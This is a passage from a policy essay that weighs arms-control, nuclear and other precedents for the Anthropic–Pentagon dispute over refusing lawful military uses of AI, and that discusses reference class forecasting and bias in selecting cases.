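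Anthropic's two exclusions were limits on use, so the IAEA is the wrong precedent to cite in support of them, even if an agency to inspect AI training would be an excellent idea.

### Why arms control is rare

These four episodes are famous, which makes arms control seem more common than it is. Vaynman counts about 225 agreements since 1713, or fewer than one a year, and finds them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. Her count even includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as those in the Treaty of Versailles.

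Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, start from the fact that arming is expensive. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 percent of everything it produced. When two rivals both arm, their relative strength often stays roughly the same, so both would be better off if they agreed not to arm. Coe and Vaynman consider the usual explanation for why they don't agree, that each fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a country that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in.

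Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors learn too much. An inspector who visits a base to check that it holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack it. A workable agreement therefore needs monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call the conflict between these requirements the transparency–security trade-off.

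They express the first requirement as an inequality. In a simplified form that ignores the discounting of future gains, a country will keep an agreement if

[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ (*p* × *G*) − *c*

Here *p* is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and *d* is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value the agreement creates by avoiding an arms race, which is the most the other side can offer as a reward. *G* is what the country would gain from the new weapons, and *c* is the cost of trying to get them. The left side is the cheater's expected loss, since the reward ends if the other side detects the attempt or if the attempt succeeds and becomes obvious. The right side is the cheater's expected gain.

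Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p* is 10 percent, *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *c* is 1. The right side is then 4, and the agreement holds if monitors would detect at least a third of attempts. If the weapons are more valuable and *G* is 80, the right side rises to 7 and monitors have to detect two-thirds. Suppose also that any inspections able to detect more than half of attempts would reveal a dangerous amount about the country's defenses. Then only the first agreement is possible, although both sides would also benefit from the second.

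Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods, and the results fit it well:

- **Iraq, 1990 to 2003.** Saddam Hussein had suspended his banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, especially at his palaces and at the office in charge of his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took his obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.
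- **Between the world wars.** The great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They failed to agree on armies and aircraft. Factories could quickly switch from civilian to military planes, so only intrusive inspections would have worked, and Britain feared that these would reveal how weak its defenses were.
- **The Cold War.** A proposed freeze on missiles and bombers failed in 1964. By the time of the first strategic arms agreement in 1972, satellites could count missile silos, and neither side had to admit inspectors.

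Together these arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This shows how much was at stake, but it doesn't mean the trade-off caused 40 percent of all arming. Coe and Vaynman chose the three periods because they differed widely, so the pattern is less likely to be peculiar to one era. But the three periods can't show how often the trade-off was the main obstacle.

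The theory also assumes that a country will respond when it detects cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, doubts this. It argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If cheaters expect no response, better monitoring will not deter them.

A list of signed treaties therefore overstates the success of arms control. It would include three of the four episodes above but omit the Baruch Plan, the 1964 freeze and every negotiation that governments thought too hopeless to begin. It would give the biological weapons ban, which one of its sponsors was violating on a vast scale, the same weight as the test ban. Most of the limits on the list would also be ones that were easy to monitor or that required the signatories to give up little, and limits on AI may have neither advantage.

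But nobody has counted the serious attempts at arms control, so we can't infer a failure rate from the rarity of agreements. In Vaynman's account, agreements become more likely when political upheaval in one country makes its rival less sure what to expect. A hostile rival might then be willing to risk an agreement if it comes with strong monitoring. A low average is a reason to doubt any particular forecast of an AI treaty, but not to stop preparing for one.

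### Learning from nuclear history without copying it

Many proposals adapt nuclear agreements to AI. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested an agency like the IAEA for superintelligence. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal would have countries regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits, and jointly restrict the supply of chips to countries that don't join. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+" that would limit how many actors can have advanced AI, set rules for its use, and provide ways to share its benefits.

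Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed this literature. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that drew explicitly on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI, then checked their reference lists for more. The 43 works she kept fall into four problem areas: the early development of a powerful technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

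Hatz's central finding is that most of the value of nuclear comparisons doesn't depend on close similarity, because researchers use nuclear history to supply concepts, to warn, and to widen the range of policies that people take seriously. She accepts the differences that critics cite when they say these comparisons fail: AI is a general-purpose technology, private companies build it, and software is hard to monitor.

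The finding holds up best for warnings. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that Soviet spies stole key ideas from the Manhattan Project despite its extraordinary secrecy. Ord warns AI developers not to delay safety work because they expect secrecy to give them a long lead when they need it. The critics' point about private companies strengthens this warning, since a company is unlikely to keep secrets better than a wartime army laboratory did.

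Concepts are more vulnerable to the critics' objections. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither superpower would attack because the other could still destroy it in return. In their version, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction," countries refrain from racing to superintelligence because rivals would sabotage the attempt. This works only if rivals can detect the attempt in time, so if AI is as hard to monitor as the critics say, the concept may describe a situation that doesn't exist. Hatz could fairly reply that the nuclear concept helped to identify the need for detection.

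Nuclear history can also make radical proposals easier to discuss. In 1946 the US government seriously proposed handing its most powerful weapon to an international body, so a similar proposal for AI is not absurd. But this only shows that governments can consider such a step, since no government in nuclear history has taken it.

The critics are most convincing when they argue against copying institutions, and most of the researchers in the review agree with them on this. Many discuss the IAEA as a model, but most also stress how poorly its methods fit software. Several propose monitoring chips instead, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make the most advanced ones. Sastry and colleagues, who support this approach, acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. They add that nuclear technology has no equivalent of a finished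 model that someone can copy and release.

Hatz's finding is limited because she included only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so it is not surprising that the researchers found that history useful. Her review clearly shows how they use the comparison, but it can't establish whether they would have learned more from aviation or the chemical industry.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

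Daley applies Coe and Vaynman's theory to AI. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. Neither country would have to stop training, but each would have warning, so that neither is surprised by the other's progress or rushes to respond to a rumor.

Each country's law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that are hard to falsify. A joint secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and could ask to visit a site if they didn't match.

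Daley's main claim is that the usual problems of verification make each other worse in the case of AI. More detailed records give more assurance but also reveal more about how a laboratory works. If the parties restrict the records to protect secrets, some doubt about compliance remains. Better AI tools for analyzing the records detect more cheating but also let the other side infer more from whatever it receives. Domestic opponents of the agreement can cite the remaining doubt to demand still more access.

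Suppose a secretariat receives only the total computation each data center performs per day. An analyst today might learn little beyond the dates of large training runs. A much better AI model might combine the totals with electricity use and product releases to estimate how efficient a laboratory's methods are. A record that was safe to share when the parties signed could therefore reveal sensitive information later.

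This is a good reason to expect trouble, but Cold War history suggests that the design of inspections can sometimes ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s, American negotiators demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere" for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realized that they couldn't accept such inspections at home. The 1987 treaty instead relied on more limited inspections, including a sensor at a Soviet missile plant that could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the others. Daley describes a possible equivalent for AI, chips that use cryptography to prove how they have been used without disclosing the training process. If engineers can make such chips reliable, it will be easier to verify compliance without exposing secrets than his argument suggests.

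Daley says his analysis assumes a shared interest in warning. If a lead in AI could give one country a permanent advantage, the leader would have little reason to join an agreement, however good the monitoring was. People disagree strongly about whether a lead in AI could do this, and the history of arms control can't settle the question because no country has turned a lead in nuclear weapons into a lasting monopoly.

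### Acting early

Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) presents the case for acting early. The organizers of a new initiative want governments, AI companies and security experts to shape the technology together before today's choices limit later options.

The record of early agreements is mixed. In the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, twelve countries, including both superpowers, banned military bases on a continent where none of them yet had much at stake. They also accepted inspections, which was easy because the inspectors would not visit anyone's home territory. The Baruch Plan was also early, but it failed. The NPT came more than twenty years after the first bomb and did better, at least partly because the superpowers had by then learned what they wanted from it.

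Acting early helps most when countries do not yet depend on what they are giving up. That may still be true of some uses of AI, such as letting a model control nuclear weapons, but it is no longer true of military AI in general, which armies already use in war.

### The call for a global framework

At a summit in Barbados on November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation of advanced models.

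A year would be very fast for an arms control treaty. The 1963 test ban followed nearly a decade of deliberation, according to an account compiled from interviews by ADST (2016), an association that records diplomats' memories. But most of Guterres's proposals aren't arms control. Countries can agree on how to test a model without giving up any military capability, and they don't need to trust a rival to benefit from a shared standard.

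His own comparisons also suggest this. The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because "we acted to hold their makers to account," according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). These are examples of safety regulation, the fourth of Hatz's problem areas, and she describes the works in that area as quite optimistic. An aircraft manufacturer normally wants its planes to be safe, and its government can inspect the factory. An argument for common safety standards can therefore draw on a fairly encouraging record, but one for limits on military AI has to rely on the much thinner record that Coe and Vaynman describe.

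Guterres also wants a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which is arms control in the ordinary sense. He told the Barbados summit that the capacity to turn AI into weapons is concentrated in two countries and a few companies. This concentration would make a treaty easier to negotiate because few parties would have to agree, but it would also let either country make the treaty pointless by refusing.

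Smaller countries have different priorities. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said her government should be able to cut off a company's models in an emergency and that this "has to be a condition of the sale." French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before selling in a market. Both proposals rely on AI companies wanting customers, so neither depends on an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

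### What this means for companies

Governments sign treaties, which usually bind companies through national law. A government that accepts IAEA inspections requires reactor owners to keep records and admit inspectors, and Daley's imaginary agreement would bind AI laboratories in the same way. If the United States joined a ban on autonomous weapons and Congress wrote it into law, an "any lawful use" clause would no longer permit those weapons. Elected officials would then have set the limit, as Thompson and Luckey want, but the government would still have to interpret it honestly.

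In arms control, each side gives something up because the other does too, whereas Anthropic refused alone. The record of treaties is therefore poor evidence of what a single company's refusal can achieve. The comparison is also of little use for questions about mass surveillance, since governments seldom bargain with their rivals over how they treat their own citizens.

The trade-off between transparency and security helps explain the contract dispute. Anthropic's exclusions, much like the biological weapons ban, were promises that nobody outside the government could check. Letting Anthropic monitor how the military used its model would have solved that problem, but few armed forces would accept a private company seeing what they were doing. Training the model to refuse certain requests avoids the need for monitoring, but the appeals court majority counted such training against Anthropic.

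Companies can also affect whether governments reach an agreement. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections are less dangerous at civilian firms that play no part in national security, because inspectors will see fewer secrets there. Many AI data centers have no national security role today, but that will be true of fewer as the military and intelligence agencies come to rely on the companies that run them. An early agreement might therefore be easier to monitor than a late one.

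Industry has both helped and hindered arms control. American chemical manufacturers helped design the inspection rules of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention and supported the treaty, even though it opened their plants to inspectors. Drug companies resisted routine inspections under the biological weapons ban because they worried about their trade secrets. AI companies have not settled on either course. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for AI development to slow down, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). A company that says it would accept limits if its rivals did should be able to say which records and buildings it would open to an inspector.

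## The same question put to all four precedents

The four precedents are easier to compare if we apply each to the same claim, that an AI company should keep the right to refuse uses that the law allows. The table gives the conclusion people usually draw from each precedent and the condition on which that conclusion depends.

| Precedent | Usual verdict | Question the history bears on | Whose conduct matters | Condition |
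|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime industry | Yes, and the company may have a duty to refuse | Is a supplier to blame for what its customer does? | The supplier | The use is a grave wrong, and the supplier knows and can withhold its help |
| Nuclear technology | No, the state must have the last word | Who should control a strategic technology? | The state and any private rival | AI makes its owner powerful enough to rival a state |
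| Telephone surveillance | Yes, because "lawful" may protect nobody | Do legal limits hold in secret? | Intelligence agencies and their overseers | Outsiders can't learn how officials read the law, or challenge it |
| Arms control | Neither, because governments should set limits together | Can rivals bind each other? | Rival governments | Each side can check the others without exposing too much of itself |

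The verdicts conflict, but the questions in the third column are mostly compatible. In 1946 Congress put nuclear technology under state control, and in 1948 American judges convicted Krupp's managers, who claimed that the state had left them no choice. We can approve of both decisions, because one was about who should own a dangerous technology and the other about who was to blame for slave labor. We can also think that the NSA's secret interpretation of the phone records law was wrong and still want a treaty on autonomous weapons.

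Some precedents are relevant to only part of the proposition. EFF urged Anthropic to refuse both surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the telephone companies' history is evidence only about surveillance.

The proposition is also ambiguous, because a "right to refuse" could mean freedom not to sell at all, a contract term that limits what the customer does after the sale, or protection from punishment for insisting on either. People who disagree about Anthropic often agree about the first and the last. Ben Thompson wrote in Stratechery that one could see replacing Anthropic with another supplier as the proper end to the dispute, and he noted almost universal dismay at the supply chain risk designation. Dean Ball, who wrote AI policy for the Trump administration, thinks companies probably shouldn't try to set policy limits on the military. But Noah Smith's Noahpinion post *If AI is a weapon,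 why don't we regulate it like one?* quotes Ball as saying that the Pentagon should simply have canceled the contract.

The precedents can conflict on the remaining issue, the contract term, because a government might insist on a use that the company considers a grave wrong. In that case, the history of wartime industry supports refusing, while nuclear history supports letting the government decide.

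### What remains in dispute

People who argue about such terms still disagree about how far to trust the government, whether other suppliers exist, whether anyone would notice misuse or could reverse it, and how powerful AI will become. Most of these are questions of fact, though nobody can answer some of them yet. Trust and reversibility also involve values, because people who agree about the risks may disagree about which are worth taking.

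On trust, each side can cite a court. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports the California court's finding of "unlawful retaliation." In Washington, Judge Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reason to fear Anthropic would stop Claude from performing functions "that the Department deems contractually authorized and necessary" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The word "deems" lets the Pentagon decide what its own contract allows.

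Whether officials have broken the law is a question of fact, but deciding whether it is worse for an elected government to abuse a power or for an unelected executive to obstruct it requires a value judgment. Even someone who trusts today's officials may want contractual limits, since these can outlast those officials. Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, suggests that a far-sighted defense secretary might welcome such terms as a restraint on a less scrupulous successor.

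It is easier to check whether other suppliers exist, but in February the answer differed for unclassified and classified systems. OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to loosen their safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems, according to Scientific American. Anthropic had until recently been the only choice for classified systems, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Stratechery quotes. Scott Rutter, a retired Army officer, argues in *Selective Virtue* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that when one company declines, the government takes its requirements to another, perhaps one with weaker commitments.

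If the government can get what it wants elsewhere, both sides' arguments are weaker, because the government has less reason to override a company's refusal and the refusal prevents less harm. Whether the company should refuse anyway is a value judgment. Tesch argued that the SS would have found its gas elsewhere, but he was still convicted.

We can't easily estimate how often misuse would be discovered, because we know only about the cases that were. The telegraph companies handed over messages for 30 years before a Senate committee exposed the practice, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude.

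Some mistakes are much easier to undo than others. Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the U.S. government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, then lifted the ban 18 days later. The secret court orders for bulk phone records lasted nine years. Nobody can reverse a death, whether it results from an autonomous weapon or from a model's refusal to help stop a missile. Evidence can help establish how long each kind of harm would last, but it can't determine how much extra weight to give a harm because it is permanent.

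Whether the nuclear precedent applies depends largely on how powerful AI becomes, which is also a factual question. Someone who doubts that AI will ever rival a military can accept everything Ben Thompson says about nuclear weapons and still reject his conclusion about Anthropic.

### The consistency test

A precedent usually has implications beyond the question a speaker cites it for, and the consistency test checks whether the speaker accepts them. The first step is to state the principle that leads the speaker from the precedent to the conclusion. The second is to apply that principle to another case, preferably one where the speaker would dislike the result. If the speaker rejects the result, the next step is to ask what distinguishes the two cases and why that difference should matter.

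Dash does well on this test. He thinks IBM's history makes refusal the least we should expect of Anthropic, and he applies the same standard to any technology platform and any government that wants its help with war crimes. A speaker who fails the test may still be right, but the precedent can't be the whole reason for their conclusion.

### Andreessen's charge

During the dispute, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Torenberg's firm, posted that everyone who had favored government control of AI now opposed it. Rob Wiblin, who has spent years calling for more government oversight of advanced AI, took this personally. He replied that Andreessen had considered only how much control the government has, while people also care what it does with that control. Wiblin says someone might support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for public safety and still object if the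 chief closes them at random and demands bribes to let people through.

The reply rebuts the charge of hypocrisy. Andreessen's sentence shows hypocrisy only if "government control" means the same thing both times. Safety rules restrict what every company may release, while the Pentagon wanted one company to remove its own restrictions. But the fire chief example applies only if the Pentagon's demand was an abuse, and the Pentagon's supporters would say that it had a legitimate reason, like a chief who closes a street because of a fire.

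Wiblin's other example requires fewer assumptions. Suppose he thinks cities should decide on zoning, but the current mayor is blocking all new housing. He can reasonably support the process and oppose the result, though he has to weigh one against the other. But if he opposed every result he disliked, his support for the process would mean very little. He therefore needs to say in advance which uses of government power he would accept even if he disagreed with them.

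Wiblin also posted the transcript on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one reader had a related worry that many people in their community had become uncritical supporters of Anthropic because its opponent was behaving badly.

We can test this by changing the company. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* cites reports that Meta would not let the Trump administration vet its models before release. Wiblin's principle that nobody in a democracy has to supply products for whatever purpose the government demands might seem to protect Meta too. Someone who wants more oversight can answer that vetting protects the public from a company's product, whereas the Pentagon wanted to use the product. That difference is relevant if the same person would also let the government vet Anthropic.

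Anthropic soon faced this test itself when, on June 12, the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Officials had found that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic called the response "disproportionate" (Insurance Journal, *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley*, 2026).

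But *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay Amodei published that month, proposed giving the government power to block models that pose unacceptable risks in any of four areas, including cybersecurity. Anthropic therefore can't consistently object to the government having such a power, but it can object to how the government used it, because Amodei also wanted outside assessment and protection against arbitrary decisions. Ball argues in *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved.

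Smith says the converse of Andreessen's charge is also true: people who opposed government control of AI now support it. The administration fits this description best. It said in its executive order on AI that it was not creating a licensing regime, then restricted Anthropic's models the same month. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had warned him that even voluntary vetting would turn into licensing.

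The case against Andreessen is less clear. In a January 2025 interview quoted by Mind Matters, he objected to officials who wanted to treat AI as the government had treated physics in the Cold War, when it classified whole areas of research. Techdirt notes that he and his partner Ben Horowitz backed Trump in 2024 partly because of Trump's promises on AI. It found no public sign that they regretted this when the administration restricted models. Their silence is weak evidence, though, and the government lifted the restrictions on Anthropic's models the day after Techdirt's article appeared. Andreessen may oppose both kinds of control and have just enjoyed his opponents' discomfort.

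Rutter accuses Anthropic of a different inconsistency. Amodei has predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, yet his company keeps building it as fast as it can. Rutter concludes that Anthropic can't claim moral authority over military uses. But Anthropic gives narrower reasons for its two exclusions, the reliability of weapons and gaps in surveillance law. Rutter's conclusion would follow if Anthropic had said that it never contributes to foreseeable harm.

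Rutter has a better point in his April complaint that Amodei wants legislation on jobs but only private contract terms on military AI. But in his June essay, Amodei called for a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and a law to stop the government from buying Americans' data for bulk analysis.

### Smith's question about weapons

Smith accepts more of the nuclear precedent's implications than most people who cite it. He argues that a state can't function without a monopoly on force, which is why Americans may own guns but not working tanks or nuclear bombs. He reasons that if advanced AI becomes as powerful as a nuclear weapon, no state can let a company keep full control of it. Although he calls Amodei a personal friend, he concludes that Anthropic should submit.

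Smith then applies the same reasoning to the public. AI agents can carry out long tasks by themselves, so he imagines an angry teenager who bypasses a coding agent's safeguards and has it design a deadly virus and find a laboratory to mail him a sample. He asks why anyone can use AI without a license if it is a weapon. Smith is more consistent here than Ben Thompson, who favors releasing models openly.

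One good answer Smith considers is that we let people drive cars, which can also kill crowds, because restricting them as we restrict guns would devastate the economy. Restricting AI agents might do the same. But he suspects the real reason we don't restrict agents this way is that nobody has yet used one to commit mass murder, just as few people thought of airliners as weapons before September 11, 2001.

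His two arguments support different remedies. The state has a reason to control a company that might rival it, while the danger of a murderous teenager is a reason to restrict customers. One way companies do this is by training restrictions into their models.

Smith also sees only two options for Anthropic, submitting to the state or trying to overthrow it. His own question suggests a third, because private manufacturers build American tanks and the government regulates them without owning or destroying them. The June order came close to answering his question, because it used export control law, which also covers weapons. The order applied only to foreigners, but in practice the American public lost access to Fable 5 as well.

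### Clark's factory

In *What Is Anthropic Thinking?* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson puts the consistency test to Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders. He reminds Clark that Amodei had compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The United States doesn't let private companies build nuclear weapons for profit. Thompson asks why the comparison should apply to export controls and international cooperation, "almost everywhere except here."

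Clark answers that AI is like a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons, and that society has to decide how to govern the factory and which of its products people may have. His example is Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, to test what its models know about nuclear technology and keep them from spreading dangerous knowledge. On this view, the nuclear comparison applies only to the few products that resemble nuclear weapons, not to a model that helps an office worker with a spreadsheet.

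This is a sensible way to limit the comparison, but Clark has to apply it consistently. The chips that Amodei wanted to keep from China can run the whole factory, including the part that makes spreadsheets. Amodei could reply that nobody can export the chips and withhold only the dangerous products. But if the products are that hard to separate, the American government has a stronger case for controlling the factory at home.

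The factory answer therefore depends on whether a company can reliably remove dangerous abilities from a model it sells to everyone. Users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, which is a reason to doubt that. The answer also works best when the company and the government agree on what to remove. In the Pentagon dispute they disagreed, and the factory comparison doesn't help decide whose judgment should prevail.

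In his June essay, Amodei uses two comparisons. For domestic regulation, he thinks AI is currently most like cars, airplanes or drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies make them badly. For relations between states, he compares it with nuclear weapons and says it may matter even more. The comparisons are compatible if the first describes today's models and the second describes those he expects soon, and he does say AI may come to resemble nuclear material.

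The comparison with drugs supports Anthropic's position on refusing lawful uses. Regulators decide which drugs a company may sell, but they don't normally require it to sell them for every lawful purpose. Pfizer, for example, restricts sales of some drugs to keep American states from using them in executions. The comparison with nuclear material supports the Pentagon's position much better. Amodei accepts that governments may then need more aggressive measures, but he doesn't say whether a company should still be able to refuse a lawful military use.

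## Choosing cases before looking at how they ended

A speaker can apply a precedent consistently and still have chosen it because of how it ended. The remedy is to choose cases before looking at how they ended. People rarely do this, partly because a case's ending is usually why they have heard of it.

### Forty promises

Suppose armies have signed 40 contracts that ban some use of a product and have broken the ban in 8 of them, a base rate of 20 percent. Newspapers reported all 8 breaches but only 2 of the 32 contracts that the armies kept, and they reported those 2 because of unrelated disputes over price. A critic who searches newspaper archives finds these 10 cases and reports that armies break such promises 80 percent of the time. The cases are real, but the rate is four times too high because the sample was selected on the outcome.

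The same mistake can produce a false cause. The critic notices that in 6 of the 8 breaches the seller could not monitor the army, and concludes that armies cheat when nobody is watching. The full set of contracts doesn't support this:

| | Seller could not monitor | Seller could monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Army broke the ban | 6 | 2 |
| Army kept the ban | 24 | 8 |
| Share broken | 20% | 20% |

Most sellers could not monitor the army, so most of those in the breach cases could not either. The critic would have seen this only by looking at the contracts that nobody wrote about.

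Professional researchers do this too. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) describes two studies that tried to explain why highway projects went over budget. The Florida study looked only at projects that had run over, so it had nothing to compare them with. The Utah study took all the projects with large overruns and a random tenth of most of the others. Flyvbjerg and colleagues dismiss both studies, which seems too harsh on Utah, since a random tenth can serve as a comparison group if the analysts weight it properly.

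### A procedure in six steps

The steps below are for forecasting how a dispute like Anthropic's will end. They combine two methods, reference class forecasting and structured analogies, and add some precautions.

1. Fix the question and the outcome to count. For example, when a company refuses a use that its government customer considers lawful, does the government get that use from the same company within two years? Two people reading the same file would usually agree on the answer. With a vaguer outcome, an analyst can switch between "the government won" and "the company was right," depending on which suits the case.
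2. Write rules for inclusion that rely only on facts someone could have known before the dispute ended. The rules might require a national government, a written refusal, and a disagreement about use and not price. Words such as "scandal" don't belong in them, because they describe the ending. Writing the rules down also makes it harder to drop an awkward case later.
3. Search for dull cases and failed ones. A tribunal's docket or a procurement office's files are better than newspapers, because officials keep them however a dispute ends. They are still incomplete, since the two sides may settle before anyone files anything.
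4. Ask people with opposed views to nominate cases, and collect their lists separately. A supporter of the Pentagon and a supporter of Anthropic will each think of cases that the other has forgotten or would prefer to forget.
5. Rate how similar each case is to the target before anyone records its outcome. Ideally the raters read descriptions without endings, and other people code the outcomes. Otherwise a rater may find a case very similar because it ended well for their side. No one can hide the ending of a case as famous as IBM's, so this precaution works best for obscure ones.
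6. Publish the whole list, including the rejected cases and the reasons for rejecting them. Critics can then change a decision they dislike and count again.

Doing all this properly could take weeks, but someone with only an afternoon can still write down the outcome and the rules before searching for cases, and ask an opponent to suggest two or three.

### From a textbook to the railways

Reference class forecasting began with a textbook project in the 1970s, when the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a course on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long the draft would take to finish, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, to think of similar teams at the same stage. Kahneman asked how those teams had done only after Fox had some in mind.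 Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He rated their own team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but schools never used the book.

Kahneman was right to ask Fox for comparable teams before asking how they had fared. Because Fox chose the teams by the work they were doing and the stage they had reached, he recalled the failures along with the successes. He already knew about these teams but had not used them in his own estimate. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that decision makers commonly treat a problem as unique and neglect the statistics of past cases.

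The story is more an illustration than a test. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's forecast "surely a fluke" and says it should not count as evidence for the outside view. The forecast also relied on one expert's memory, which is a poor substitute for a search for comparable cases.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, based forecasts on data rather than memory. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes his method in three steps. The forecaster picks a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, finds out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution.

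In Flyvbjerg's data on transport projects, rail projects cost on average 45 percent more than forecast and attracted about half the expected passengers. Cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years. He infers that the forecasts are biased, because honest errors would scatter around zero and shrink as methods improved. He attributes the bias partly to optimism and partly to planners who deliberately understate costs to get their projects approved.

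In 2004 the British government began requiring local authorities applying for transport funding to increase their cost estimates by an "uplift" based on past projects. The size of the uplift depends on how sure the authority wants to be of staying within budget.

| Type of project | Average overrun | Uplift for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Uplift for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 20% | 15% | 32% |
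| Bridges and tunnels | 34% | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 45% | 40% | 57% |

The road figures come from 172 completed projects, 80 percent of which exceeded their budgets by no more than 32 percent. A planner who expects a motorway to cost £100 million and wants to be 80 percent sure of staying within budget should therefore ask for £132 million.

The first recorded use was on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25 percent for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Reviewers working for a committee of the Scottish Parliament applied the official uplifts to the base cost. They found that a budget of £357 million would have an even chance of being enough, and a budget of £400 million would have an 80 percent chance.

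### What counts as an overrun

Flyvbjerg's figures have fierce critics. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attack the 2002 study that much of his work relies on. Forster (2018), in *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, sets out both sides. The critics object that the study's 258 projects were not a representative sample, that they spanned 20 countries and most of a century, and that a single uplift is too simple.

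Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that the 2002 study itself said the sample was probably unrepresentative. They think the real overruns are larger, because managers of badly run projects have reason to withhold their figures. That is plausible, but outsiders can't easily check it, since many sources supplied data only under non-disclosure agreements. A later dataset of 2,062 projects gave similar results.

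A second dispute is more useful to anyone counting precedents. In Flyvbjerg's data, 86 percent of transport projects went over budget. The critics cite an Australian study of 836 projects in which only 34 percent did. Flyvbjerg counts from the decision to build, because he wants to know whether decision makers had good information. The Australian researchers mainly counted from the award of the main contracts, by which time many estimates had already risen. They also had no early figures for 68 percent of the projects, and assumed that those projects had no early overruns. When they collected data by hand for 51 projects, 65 percent had gone over budget.

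The share of transport projects that exceed their budgets is 34, 65 or 86 percent, depending largely on which budget we use and how we treat missing figures. An analyst who chose the definition after seeing these results could support almost any view of the construction industry.

The evidence that reference class forecasting improves forecasts is less clear than its supporters suggest. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, studied 107 projects and found an average overrun of 38 percent before governments adopted the method and 5 percent afterwards. This doesn't show that projects became cheaper, because a bigger budget is easier to keep to. Flyvbjerg himself warns that builders may spend a reserve simply because it is there. Themsen (2019), in *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation*, followed a Danish project worth 23.6 billion kroner that missed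 its objectives although its planners had used the method. One failure doesn't refute the method, since even a sound budget with an 80 percent chance of being enough will be too small one time in five.

Nobody has 172 comparable disputes between governments and suppliers, so an argument about Anthropic can't rely on the same kind of statistics. Biased forecasting is still a problem, because people who cite precedents in policy debates are often more like a city competing for railway money than a team that wants to know when it will finish its textbook. Flyvbjerg thinks the method is unlikely to work in such conditions unless independent reviewers check the forecasts and inaccurate forecasters are penalized. Policy debates have no such reviewers, which is the main reason to publish the list of cases so that opponents can check it.

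### Eight disguised conflicts

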